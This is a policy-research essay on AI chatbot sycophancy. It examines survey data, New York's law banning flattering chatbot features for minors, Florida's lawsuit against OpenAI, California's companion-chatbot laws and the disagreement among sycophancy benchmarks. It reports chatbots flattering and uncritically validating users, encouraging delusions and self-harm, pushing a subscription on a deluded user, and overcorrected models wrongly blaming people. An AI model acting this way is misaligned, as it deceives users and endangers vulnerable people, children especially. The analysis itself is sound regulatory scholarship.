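The argument about deliberate harm did about as well as the arguments about error and unpredictability, which suggests that people didn't want tests mainly because they suspected companies' motives. Democrats and Republicans were also almost equally likely to be convinced that companies harm customers on purpose (83% and 85%). In Stone's terms, people found intentional and inadvertent causes about equally good reasons for the same rule.

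Many respondents also accepted the opposite view of companies, with 59% convinced that a company has no interest in harming its customers and that the market will solve the problem. Since 82% accepted the argument about deliberate harm, at least 41% must have found both convincing. These figures include people who found an argument only "somewhat convincing". Still, people who accept both arguments don't have a theory of what companies want that is firm enough to rule either one out.

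The Program for Public Consultation found that 79% favored the tests, but it asked for this final opinion only after people had read all the arguments. It had no comparison group that read none, so we can't tell whether any argument changed anyone's mind. The questions were about programs that make decisions about people, and views on chatbots that flatter their users may differ.

Another proposal in the survey would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained an AI program. The main argument for it was that tests can check only a program's outputs, and not all of them, so officials need to look inside. This claim about how AI works convinced 78% of respondents, but 59% were also convinced by the counterargument, part of which was that what happens "under the hood" shouldn't matter if the program works. In the end, 74% favored the proposal, slightly fewer than favored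 the tests. Claims about AI's inner workings seem to persuade people about as much as claims about its effects.

### From general demand to particular rules

In a release about the survey, CISSM, a research center at the same university, described the public as wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". That fits the low confidence in companies and government that Pew found. It also suggests that much of the demand for AI regulation comes from people comparing two things they distrust, which they can do without a theory of why a chatbot behaves as it does.

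Such demand for regulation may weaken when a rule involves a visible trade-off. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a survey of 2,036 people in early 2026 for Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Support for international cooperation on AI was 47%, but fell to 34% if the United States would have to give up some control. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that Americans had no clear preference for international over national rules, although people across the seven countries leaned towards international ones. In the Fathom survey, 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them, a goal that few people would oppose, whatever they believe about how AI works.

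Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups different explanations of the same behavior. One group would read that a company made its chatbot flattering to keep people using it, another that the flattery was an unwanted result of training, and a third only that the chatbot flatters people. The researchers would check that each group had understood and accepted its explanation, then ask about particular laws. These would include output rules, which limit what a chatbot may say whatever the cause, and process rules, which govern how companies design, train, test or select chatbots.

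None of the surveys and experiments above did this. Stone's account predicts that the first group would most strongly support punishing companies or forbidding them to train chatbots for engagement, and that the second would prefer mandatory tests for sycophancy. All three groups might still agree equally strongly that AI needs regulation, in which case a poll that asked only that question would miss any effect the explanations had on which law each group wanted.

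## Which theories of chatbots appear in laws and lawsuits?

On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that forbids chatbots from flattering children. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Some of these bans depend on a particular idea of why chatbots cause harm, while others would make sense whatever the cause.

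Despite its name, the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps that play a friend or partner. It applies to any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and customer-service, research and technical tools that can't discuss other subjects. Companies must check a user's age before offering any of the twelve features. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and a court order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them.

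### What New York's twelve clauses assume

Legislators often explain their reasons in findings at the start of an act, but this act has none, so the last column of the table is an inference from its wording.

| Clause | Banned for users under 18 | Assumed cause of harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions | Human-like presentation |
| (b) | Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Human-like presentation |
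| (c) | Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Human-like presentation |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | None |
| (e) | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | The chatbot draws out feelings the child did not raise |
| (f) | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old | Memory |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" | Children wrongly think it has a mind |
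| (h) | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, which the attorney general may add by regulation | Human-like presentation |
| (i) | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | None |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | The chatbot separates the child from people who could help |
| (k) | Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Pursuit of engagement |
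| (l) | Sexually explicit material | None |

Most of the clauses assume that a child who takes a chatbot for a person, or responds to it as if it were one, will trust it too much or grow too attached to it. This is a theory about children more than about chatbots. Chen and colleagues' experiments support only part of it. Their companion video led adults to see more of a mind in LLMs but hardly changed how often they followed a chatbot's answers. Children may react differently, and the experiment didn't measure attachment.

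Clause (g) also implies that chatbots can't feel anything, which is still an unsettled question, because it refers to a chatbot deceiving a child about its non-sentient nature.

The flattery clause, the shortest of the twelve, covers features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It does not define either word or give a cause or motive. In January, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) banned only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". It listed them among ways to "simulate companionship", alongside claims to be someone's friend or coach. The drafters therefore first treated flattery as part of pretending to be a friend, which differs from both the engagement explanation and the training explanation. By May, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026) had dropped the companionship heading and the safety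 condition, leaving the clause in its final form.

Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues give the drafters' original idea some support, since training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. But warmth training can't be the whole explanation, because base models lean towards users' opinions before anyone has trained them to sound friendly.

The engagement explanation appears only in clause (k), which hardly changed between January and the final text. It is based on the assumption that keeping users engaged can conflict with a chatbot's safety rules and sometimes takes priority over them. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved roughly this kind of conflict, but during training. Clause (k) instead covers outputs that override "guardrails" in a conversation, as though the guardrails were always separate from the model. This is close to Lin's fifth misconception, that safety training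 is a removable filter.

Clause (f), on memory, matches a cause of sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, but nothing in the bill's history suggests that the drafters had this in mind. The January text listed memory as another way to simulate companionship.

The law also makes companies responsible for "design features", a phrase that fits the engagement explanation better than the training explanation. An operator can break the law without intending the flattery. But a company could argue in court that flattery is an accident of training and therefore not a design feature. If a judge took that argument seriously, the court would have to consider what causes sycophancy, even though the clause doesn't mention the cause.

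### How New York's bill came about

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, introduced the bill. She developed it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also describes the bill as written in partnership with James. Gonzalez's committee approved it on February 25, along with a bill to stop AI from impersonating licensed professionals (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, 2026).

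The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, opposed the bill in a May memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). It objected that the definition of a chatbot covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. It listed examples and argued that "none of these tools pose the companion-chatbot harms." It also warned that the bill would effectively ban minors from using educational and research tools.

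The same memo shows that some of the bill's ideas came from New York's existing law on AI companions, which defined them as systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by keeping data from earlier conversations, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and carrying on a personal dialogue. Clauses (e) and (f) of the bill turn two parts of that definition into prohibitions that apply to all chatbots.

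The legislature made several changes that companies would have welcomed. The January bill would have let injured people sue. If someone harmed themselves after a chatbot had encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. The bill would also have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". By May, the legislature had removed these provisions. In the final version, it renamed the "advanced chatbot" a "covered AI companion", as if accepting the Council's distinction, but kept the broad definition almost word for word. It also added the exception for research and technical tools. These changes resemble what the opponents had asked for, but the legislature may have had other reasons. For example, a ban on "I" would have been awkward to enforce even if no company had complained.

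The flattery clause became stricter in the meantime, since it no longer depended on a threat to the user's safety. Company lobbying can't easily explain this change.

Both chambers passed the bill in the first week of June. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, said the bill was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". It listed more than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners in the state as supporters. The Assembly vote was unanimous, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill there, said legislators had to prevent more deaths like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blames his suicide on ChatGPT.

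At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose son had also died at 16 after long conversations with a chatbot. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Hochul said the chatbot had been "actively encouraging him to end his own life". Her remark describes what the chatbot said, not why, and bears most directly on clause (i). Hochul also presented the law as building on New York's earlier act against addictive social media feeds. Gonzalez said that companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers", and Bores spoke of "predatory AI algorithms". In their speeches, then, the politicians emphasized companies' motives more than the text of their law does.

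In a statement, Hochul objected to companies "peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pose as friends (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). She was also running for reelection (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains the strongest form of the engagement explanation. Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, and that sycophancy is a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". Longer conversations allegedly benefit OpenAI by persuading people to buy subscriptions and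 by providing more training data.

The complaint also contains parts of the training explanation. It describes ChatGPT as learning from human trainers and having its parameters adjusted on large sets of data. It states that ChatGPT mimics emotion "because it predicts that is how a human would respond", and the next paragraph begins "This is purposeful." Both statements could be true if OpenAI knew what prediction would produce and chose to keep it. But prediction would explain the behavior even if OpenAI had no plan to manipulate anyone. Florida's lawyers leave both possibilities open when they call ChatGPT's friendliness to teenagers reckless at best and willful at worst. In Deborah Stone's terms, they offer the court an inadvertent cause and an intentional one.

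Some of the complaint's factual claims are wrong or only partly right. It describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. ChatGPT did become more sycophantic that spring, but researchers had already measured sycophancy in other companies' models in 2022 and 2023. The complaint also states that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep improving by learning from its conversations, but this can be true only of later models that the company trains on users' chats.

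Florida's evidence shows that ChatGPT agrees a great deal, but not that OpenAI intended it to. The complaint cites the *Washington Post*'s analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", though many of those answers may have been correct. The most striking example is Allan Brooks, who had not completed high school and came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in Brooks's chat logs that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. It also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to continue, which he bought immediately. This links flattery directly to revenue, but only in one case, and it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI planned it.

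In its section on how OpenAI profits from sycophancy, Florida relies heavily on outside experts who state the motive as a fact. A psychologist calls chatbots "designed to be sycophantic", and an article from an addiction-treatment site says that AI "is designed to keep users hooked". Florida doesn't mention the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to training or the tests in which HH, a version of GPT-4o, brought more users back, though both are better evidence for the engagement explanation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida also cites OpenAI's April 2025 statement on GPT-4o's flattery. But in that statement OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is closer to the training explanation.

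Florida may not need to prove the motive to win. In its complaint, the state argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair because it caused consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. A court could accept this without deciding why ChatGPT flatters people. The motive matters more to the state's claim against Altman personally, which is that his conduct was reckless and willful.

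### What other attorneys general have asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the recipients, along with smaller firms such as Character.ai and Replika. The letter followed a Connecticut lawsuit that blamed a murder-suicide on delusions allegedly encouraged by a chatbot. The attorneys general asked for stronger safeguards, more rigorous testing and protections for children. Testing makes sense if chatbots can go wrong without anyone intending it, so the demand for it fits the training explanation at least as well as the engagement explanation.

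Six months later, James served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for records, on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The states wanted records of how OpenAI advertises, keeps users engaged, and handles personal and health data, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). They also asked about ChatGPT's sycophancy and its treatment of children and older people. The investigators may suspect that engagement and sycophancy are linked, since they asked about both, but a subpoena seeks evidence and doesn't commit them to a theory. OpenAI's records could show whether anyone chose agreeable versions of ChatGPT to keep users engaged, which outsiders can't currently establish. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

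Eight states then sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy describes the suits as consumer-protection cases over harm to children and the deception of adults. In Arizona's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the alleged deception is likewise about ChatGPT's safety. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the states allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These cases center on the difference between what OpenAI told customers and what its product did. A company can mislead people about a dangerous product whether the danger is deliberate or accidental, so the states can argue deception without establishing what causes sycophancy.

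### California's move from disclosure to audits

California has regulated companion chatbots twice, with different theories each time. An early version of its first law, SB 243 (2025), would have prohibited companies from using a chatbot to get people to use it more, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). That rule was based on the engagement explanation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the enacted law instead requires companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell children that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material. Telling a child that a chatbot is AI helps only if the child might think otherwise or forget it. The reminders to take breaks still reflect a worry about overuse,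 but they leave it to the child to stop.

Lobbying probably contributed to this. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that several industry groups first opposed SB 243, then supported it after winning significant concessions. They preferred it to a rival bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. This documented change of position in return for weaker rules is better evidence of influence than the resemblance between New York's amendments and business complaints.

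The second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, mainly regulates process. Starting in July 2027, companies must assess and document the risks to children from a companion chatbot's design, configuration and operation before they release a new or substantially modified version. Independent auditors will check compliance and certify their results under penalty of perjury, according to the legislative summaries on CalMatters (2026). Public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm can sue. DanvilleSanRamon reports that Newsom also signed two bills on standards for independent AI auditors.

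Legislators can write a rule of this kind without knowing in advance why a chatbot causes harm, but they have to assume that companies can find the danger before release if made to look. The April 2025 update, for example, was released without any test that measured sycophancy.

Causal theories still appeared in the drafting. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as tools that simulate human connection through "sophisticated speech-mimicking algorithms". This description is accurate as far as it goes, but it resembles the "stochastic parrots" idea, which Lin criticizes as a complete description of an LLM. A companion bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), came closer to addressing motive. It defines sycophantic behavior as validating users with the purpose or effect of optimizing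 engagement. "Purpose" corresponds to the engagement explanation, while "effect" would cover a company that never wanted flattery but gained users from it. Agreement with neither that purpose nor that effect would fall outside the definition, however wrong the answer. The official summary of the enacted SB 1119 mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data and AI policy nonprofit, told LaCasse that the California law also bars emotionally manipulative behavior, so it isn't purely about process.

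A business group and a children's advocacy group both opposed SB 1119. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. The California Senate's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* lists the Children's Advocacy Institute among the opponents and the campaign group Encode AI among the supporters. Later versions of the bill dropped a general duty to keep chatbots from posing unreasonable risks to minors, the automatic delivery of audit reports to the attorney general, and punitive damages for injured children. These changes are consistent with the Chamber's opposition, but the summaries don't record who asked for them.

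### Companies write theories into law too

Engagement has become a common subject of state bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) finds that the first chatbot laws dealt mostly with disclosure and crisis hotlines, while bills in 2026 often include limits on optimizing for engagement. Companies have also helped write state chatbot bills. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), a National Public Radio investigation published in September 2026, reports that technology companies have been seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

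Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found strikingly similar bills in six states. Each resembled a recent Oregon law but added exceptions that would protect AI companies from liability in some circumstances. Google intervened on at least three of the bills. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, objected that legislators would feel they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected.

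Exempting every chatbot except companion apps implies that the harm comes from products built to act as friends or lovers. The Business Council made that argument openly in New York, but legislators rejected the distinction and kept their broad definition. That theory doesn't easily explain why several of the best-known tragedies involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. Florida's complaint describes Adam Raine's conversations with it at length. Companies have an obvious interest in the narrower theory, but that doesn't make it false, because an app that plays a romantic partner may well be riskier than a homework tool.

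### Who carried the theories into law?

The documents are good evidence that advocates and attorneys general had influence. In New York, the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group and the bill's supporters all named advocates and the attorney general as authors or partners. Attorney General James's office helped write the law, will enforce it and can ban more features by regulation. It also issued the multistate subpoena, so the same office has pursued similar concerns through both legislation and litigation.

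In his lawsuit, Florida's Republican attorney general calls sycophancy a "design feature" that endangers teenagers, quoting a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, which in turn cites Australia's online-safety regulator. The same group helped Democratic legislators in New York write their bill. Florida's complaint also takes much of its material from private lawsuits, including the one that Raine's parents filed, and cites them paragraph by paragraph.

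Bereaved parents influenced the bill's politics more visibly than its theories of chatbots. Bores and Hochul both used a child's death to argue for the bill, and such stories probably helped make the Assembly vote unanimous. But the January text already had the clauses on companionship, engagement and self-harm, and a parent's account of a conversation alone can't explain why the drafters gave companionship nine subclauses and engagement one.

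There is little evidence that the public's own theories influenced the law. Surveys have found broad support for child safety, which may explain why legislators wanted to act in an election year, but legislators couldn't tell from it whether to ban the word "I", restrict memory or require audits. None of the New York bill's three versions cites public beliefs about how chatbots work. Florida's claims resemble the engagement explanation that Reddit users gave, but the users and the state's lawyers could both have got it from the same newspapers. Several of the complaint's central examples come from press reports.

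For the same reason, similar wording is weak evidence. New York's January bill and Florida's June complaint both objected to chatbots that use the first person, but neither refers to the other, and the idea was already common among critics of human-like AI. A better test is whether a rule would have been different if its drafters had believed something else. By that test, the engagement explanation probably accounts for New York's clause (k), which would be hard to justify without it. The flattery clause could have been written by people who believed either explanation or had not considered why chatbots flatter.

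## Do mistaken theories produce badly aimed rules?

New York's flattery clause doesn't depend on any theory of why chatbots flatter people, but its engagement clause does. To see how much a mistake about the cause would matter, we can compare what a rule would change if the engagement explanation were true with what it would change if the training explanation were true. A rule is badly aimed if it achieves little under the explanation that turns out to be right. The law has not yet taken effect, so the entries in the table are predictions.

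| Rule | If companies make chatbots agreeable to keep users | If agreeableness is a by-product of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sycophantic outputs | Makes flattery costly, if regulators can recognize it | Forces companies to fix a fault they didn't intend, if regulators can recognize it |
| Ban on optimizing for engagement | Removes the main reason for flattery | Leaves most of it in place |
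| Duty to test before release | Reveals flattery, but stops it only if the law sets a limit | Catches a fault the company may have missed |
| Notices to users | Makes flattery slightly less profitable | Changes very little |
| Liability for harm | Makes harmful flattery costly | Gives companies a reason to look for the fault, unless plaintiffs must prove intent |

Both explanations are partly true, so the real effect of each rule would probably fall between the two columns.

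### A ban on optimizing for engagement

Suppose a law barred companies from using return visits or time spent chatting to train a chatbot or choose which version to release. The law might have made a difference in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had brought more users back, but it would not have restricted the use of thumbs-up feedback in the same update.

Ordinary ratings of replies can reward sycophancy, even without engagement data. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public collections of ratings. Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and hedging than rejected ones.

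Legislators could extend the ban to ratings, but much of the sycophancy would remain. The three small models that Yang and colleagues tested were nearly as sycophantic before preference tuning as after it. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final training stage that rewards answers that software can verify. That stage uses neither engagement data nor ratings.

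The Business Council called New York's engagement clause "vague and circular" because it doesn't say where optimizing engagement ends and giving a helpful answer begins. This is a fair criticism of a clause about outputs, since people also come back to a chatbot that gives good advice. The criticism is weaker against a rule about companies' internal decisions, because a regulator could ask for records showing which measures a company used to decide on a release.

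### Tests, notices and lawsuits

A duty to test for sycophancy makes the most sense if sycophancy is an unintended result of training, because the company may not know it is there. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025. A company that wanted flattery could run the test, file the result and release the chatbot anyway, so the law would also need to limit how sycophantic a chatbot can be or make companies publish their scores.

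The test would have to resemble real use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found different rates of sycophancy in replies from chat interfaces and replies from the programming interface that developers use. A company that tested only the programming interface could certify behavior its customers never see. Short tests may also miss sycophancy that appears when users push back. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others.

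Notices don't change the chatbot, so they depend on users to protect themselves. The warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. But they made people slightly less likely to want to use it again, so a mandatory warning might reduce what a company gains from flattery. Cheng and colleagues recommend telling users about the risks as an immediate step, and suggest that developers consider restricting use in socially sensitive situations.

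Whether liability works under both explanations depends on whether plaintiffs must prove intent. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026), which covers designs that trick or pressure users, explains that US law can treat conduct as deceptive without any intent to deceive. App makers therefore have to look for deceptive designs that they created by accident. Under the same standard, an AI company could not escape liability by showing that flattery was a by-product of training. If plaintiffs had to prove intent, liability would work only where the engagement explanation was true and the company's documents showed it. Under either standard, lawsuits are likely to follow only severe harm, since few people would sue because a chatbot excused them for canceling on a friend.

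### Where does encouragement become flattery?

A regulator doesn't need to know what causes sycophantic outputs to enforce a ban on them, because it only has to read the replies. But it must be able to tell flattery from encouragement. New York's law defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy", and Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" would break it.

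A court that consulted a dictionary could bring the question of motive back in. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) collects definitions from five dictionaries, most of which describe praising people insincerely or for personal gain. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) argues that AI sycophancy comes from training and design, not from calculated self-interest on the system's part. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot can't be sycophantic in the ordinary sense, though that argument would be harder to make about "flattery".

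Researchers define sycophancy more precisely. ELEPHANT, the benchmark behind Yang and colleagues' advice test, uses Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. It counts a reply as socially sycophantic if the reply protects the user's face too much. The first version looked for five behaviors: validating emotions, endorsing the user's conduct, hedging, suggesting only ways to cope, and accepting the assumptions in a question. On open-ended requests for advice, LLMs validated emotions in 76% of replies and accepted the user's assumptions in 90%, compared with 22% and 60% for human advisers.

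These rates show that a chatbot validates people more than human advisers do, but not that any single reply was flattery. Accepting a question as asked can't be wrong in itself, since the human advisers also accepted most questions that way. That is a problem for a law like New York's, which sets penalties per violation. The human standard is also open to dispute. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes an exchange in *Science* in which a critic, Meng, questioned using highly rated online comments and expert replies as a baseline in a related study by Cheng and others, noting that people flatter each other too.

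A later version of ELEPHANT includes a test that needs no human baseline. It gives the model the same quarrel twice, told once from each side, and counts the model as sycophantic if it clears both people. A chatbot would not necessarily fail if it told the man he was right to cancel, then told his friend she was right to be angry and had done nothing wrong, since both could be true. It would fail if it also said he had done nothing wrong. A regulator could run this test on hundreds of quarrels, although in some nobody may be at fault.

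### Do the measures agree?

Sycophancy benchmarks can give the same model opposite rankings. SycEval, the source of Yang and colleagues' factual test, measures whether a model changes its answer when the user objects. It ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. Ye and colleagues argue that the two measure different behaviors, since a model trained not to give in on facts may still validate whatever people say about their private lives. A company's model could therefore pass one test and fail the other, and a law that required "a sycophancy test" would let the company choose the test its model passes.

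Small choices within a benchmark can also affect the measured rate of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval varies both the timing and the strength of the user's objections, which makes their effects hard to separate. It cites other work in which phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured rate.

Experts don't agree on which behaviors are sycophantic either. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that any expert could stand in for any other. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.96. A large panel could therefore produce a stable list of sycophantic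 behaviors, but two expert witnesses in court could easily contradict each other.

The same survey suggests what such a list might contain. The experts rated abandoning a correct answer after the user objects as the most sycophantic behavior, and they also rated unwarranted praise as clearly sycophantic (1.74). They were close to neutral about deferential language (0.21). A ban on the first two behaviors would have wide expert support, but it would not cover much of what ELEPHANT measures, such as accepting the user's one-sided account of a quarrel.

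Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured whether people perceive a model's replies as sycophantic. Rehani and colleagues have since measured this by asking 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. People who rated the chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less, and people who rated it as more excited trusted it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust, so readers may not treat it as a warning sign.

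Rehani and colleagues also had three LLMs apply the scale. The LLMs' ratings reliably distinguished deliberately flattering chatbots from challenging ones, but the gap was much larger than in people's ratings (Cohen's *d* of 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 2.3 in one of the human studies). A regulator who relied on automated graders might see a clear line where people would see a gradual difference. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) divides validation into five levels, but a legislator would still have to choose the level at which a fine applies.

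A legislature could instead define sycophancy by its effects. The version of California's SB 1119 that Ye and colleagues examined covered behavior likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar rule in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bans interface designs that deceive or manipulate people or impair their ability to choose freely. Neither wording depends on a company's motive. But regulators enforcing such a rule against a chatbot would need to know which replies impair people's judgment, and researchers have only begun to test this.

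### What happens when training overcorrects

A company facing fines for flattery might make its chatbot too critical. Cheng and colleagues asked models for "direct advice, even if critical" when having them judge posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". With this request, Llama 4 Scout wrongly cleared 8% of the people Reddit had blamed, down from 34%. But it wrongly blamed 77% of the people Reddit had cleared, up from 38%, and its overall accuracy fell. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose slightly, so the effect depends on the model.

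Training can cause the same problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions that they had answered wrongly, with a simulated user offering the right answer. Models trained on examples of resisting the user accepted only 27% to 47% of these valid corrections, while models trained to reason about the user's claim accepted 65% to 80%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests that giving in to unsupported pressure and accepting good evidence are hard to separate because they rely on overlapping parts of the model.

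Companies also can't rely on simply telling models not to be sycophantic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that this helped some models, left others largely unchanged and made some worse. New York's law penalizes flattery but not unfair criticism, which gives companies a reason to err on the harsh side. A testing rule could avoid this by also failing chatbots that regularly blame people who have done nothing wrong.

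### Who should carry the burden?

In a May 2026 memo, the Business Council argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would prohibit ordinary, useful behavior. A tutor that told a student "I think you did a great job on that answer" would break the ban on personal opinions. The Council also objected that companies could be liable even if their chatbot always disclosed that it was AI, and would have no chance to correct a mistake before facing penalties. It said New York's existing law on AI companions had been in force for less than six months and deserved time to work.

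The Council strained the bill's wording when it listed "How can I help you today?" as an emotional question that the bill would ban. Its claim that tutoring and coding tools don't pose the harms of companion chatbots may be true of emotional attachment, but Bo and colleagues' experiment suggests that flattery can do harm in a homework tool too. The objection that companies would get no chance to correct mistakes is more serious, because a company acting in good faith can't know in advance what counts as flattery. The memo didn't mention the flattery clause.

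The Council also objected that the bill would cover developers who supply models to other companies, since developers can't control how those companies use the models. Whether these developers should be exempt depends largely on what causes flattery. If it comes from a product's pursuit of engagement, the company that runs the product is the right one to hold responsible. If it comes mainly from training, that company may have bought a sycophantic model and be able to do little more than rewrite the system prompt. Exempting the developer would then protect the only party able to fix the problem.

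The reply to the Council is that companies know their own systems and should carry the burden of making them safe. Common Sense Media implied this when it said, as Bloomberg Government reported, that technology companies should stop "using our children as guinea pigs". Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former federal consumer-protection officials, lists questions that only the companies can answer, such as what they knew about sycophancy before release, whether they had compared the effects of sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions on user growth, and whether executives' pay depended on how much people used the product.

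Companies don't always know how their systems behave, as OpenAI's missing test shows, but they can find out far more easily than a parent or a regulator can. That is a good argument for making them test and disclose the results, but a weaker one for punishing them under an undefined word, because a company can know its own system and still not know how a court will interpret that word.

### The protests over GPT-4o

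Some users want to keep agreeable chatbots. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The next day, Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) reported that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that users missed a style that could feel supportive or even complimentary, and that some canceled their subscriptions. Altman announced the model's return the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

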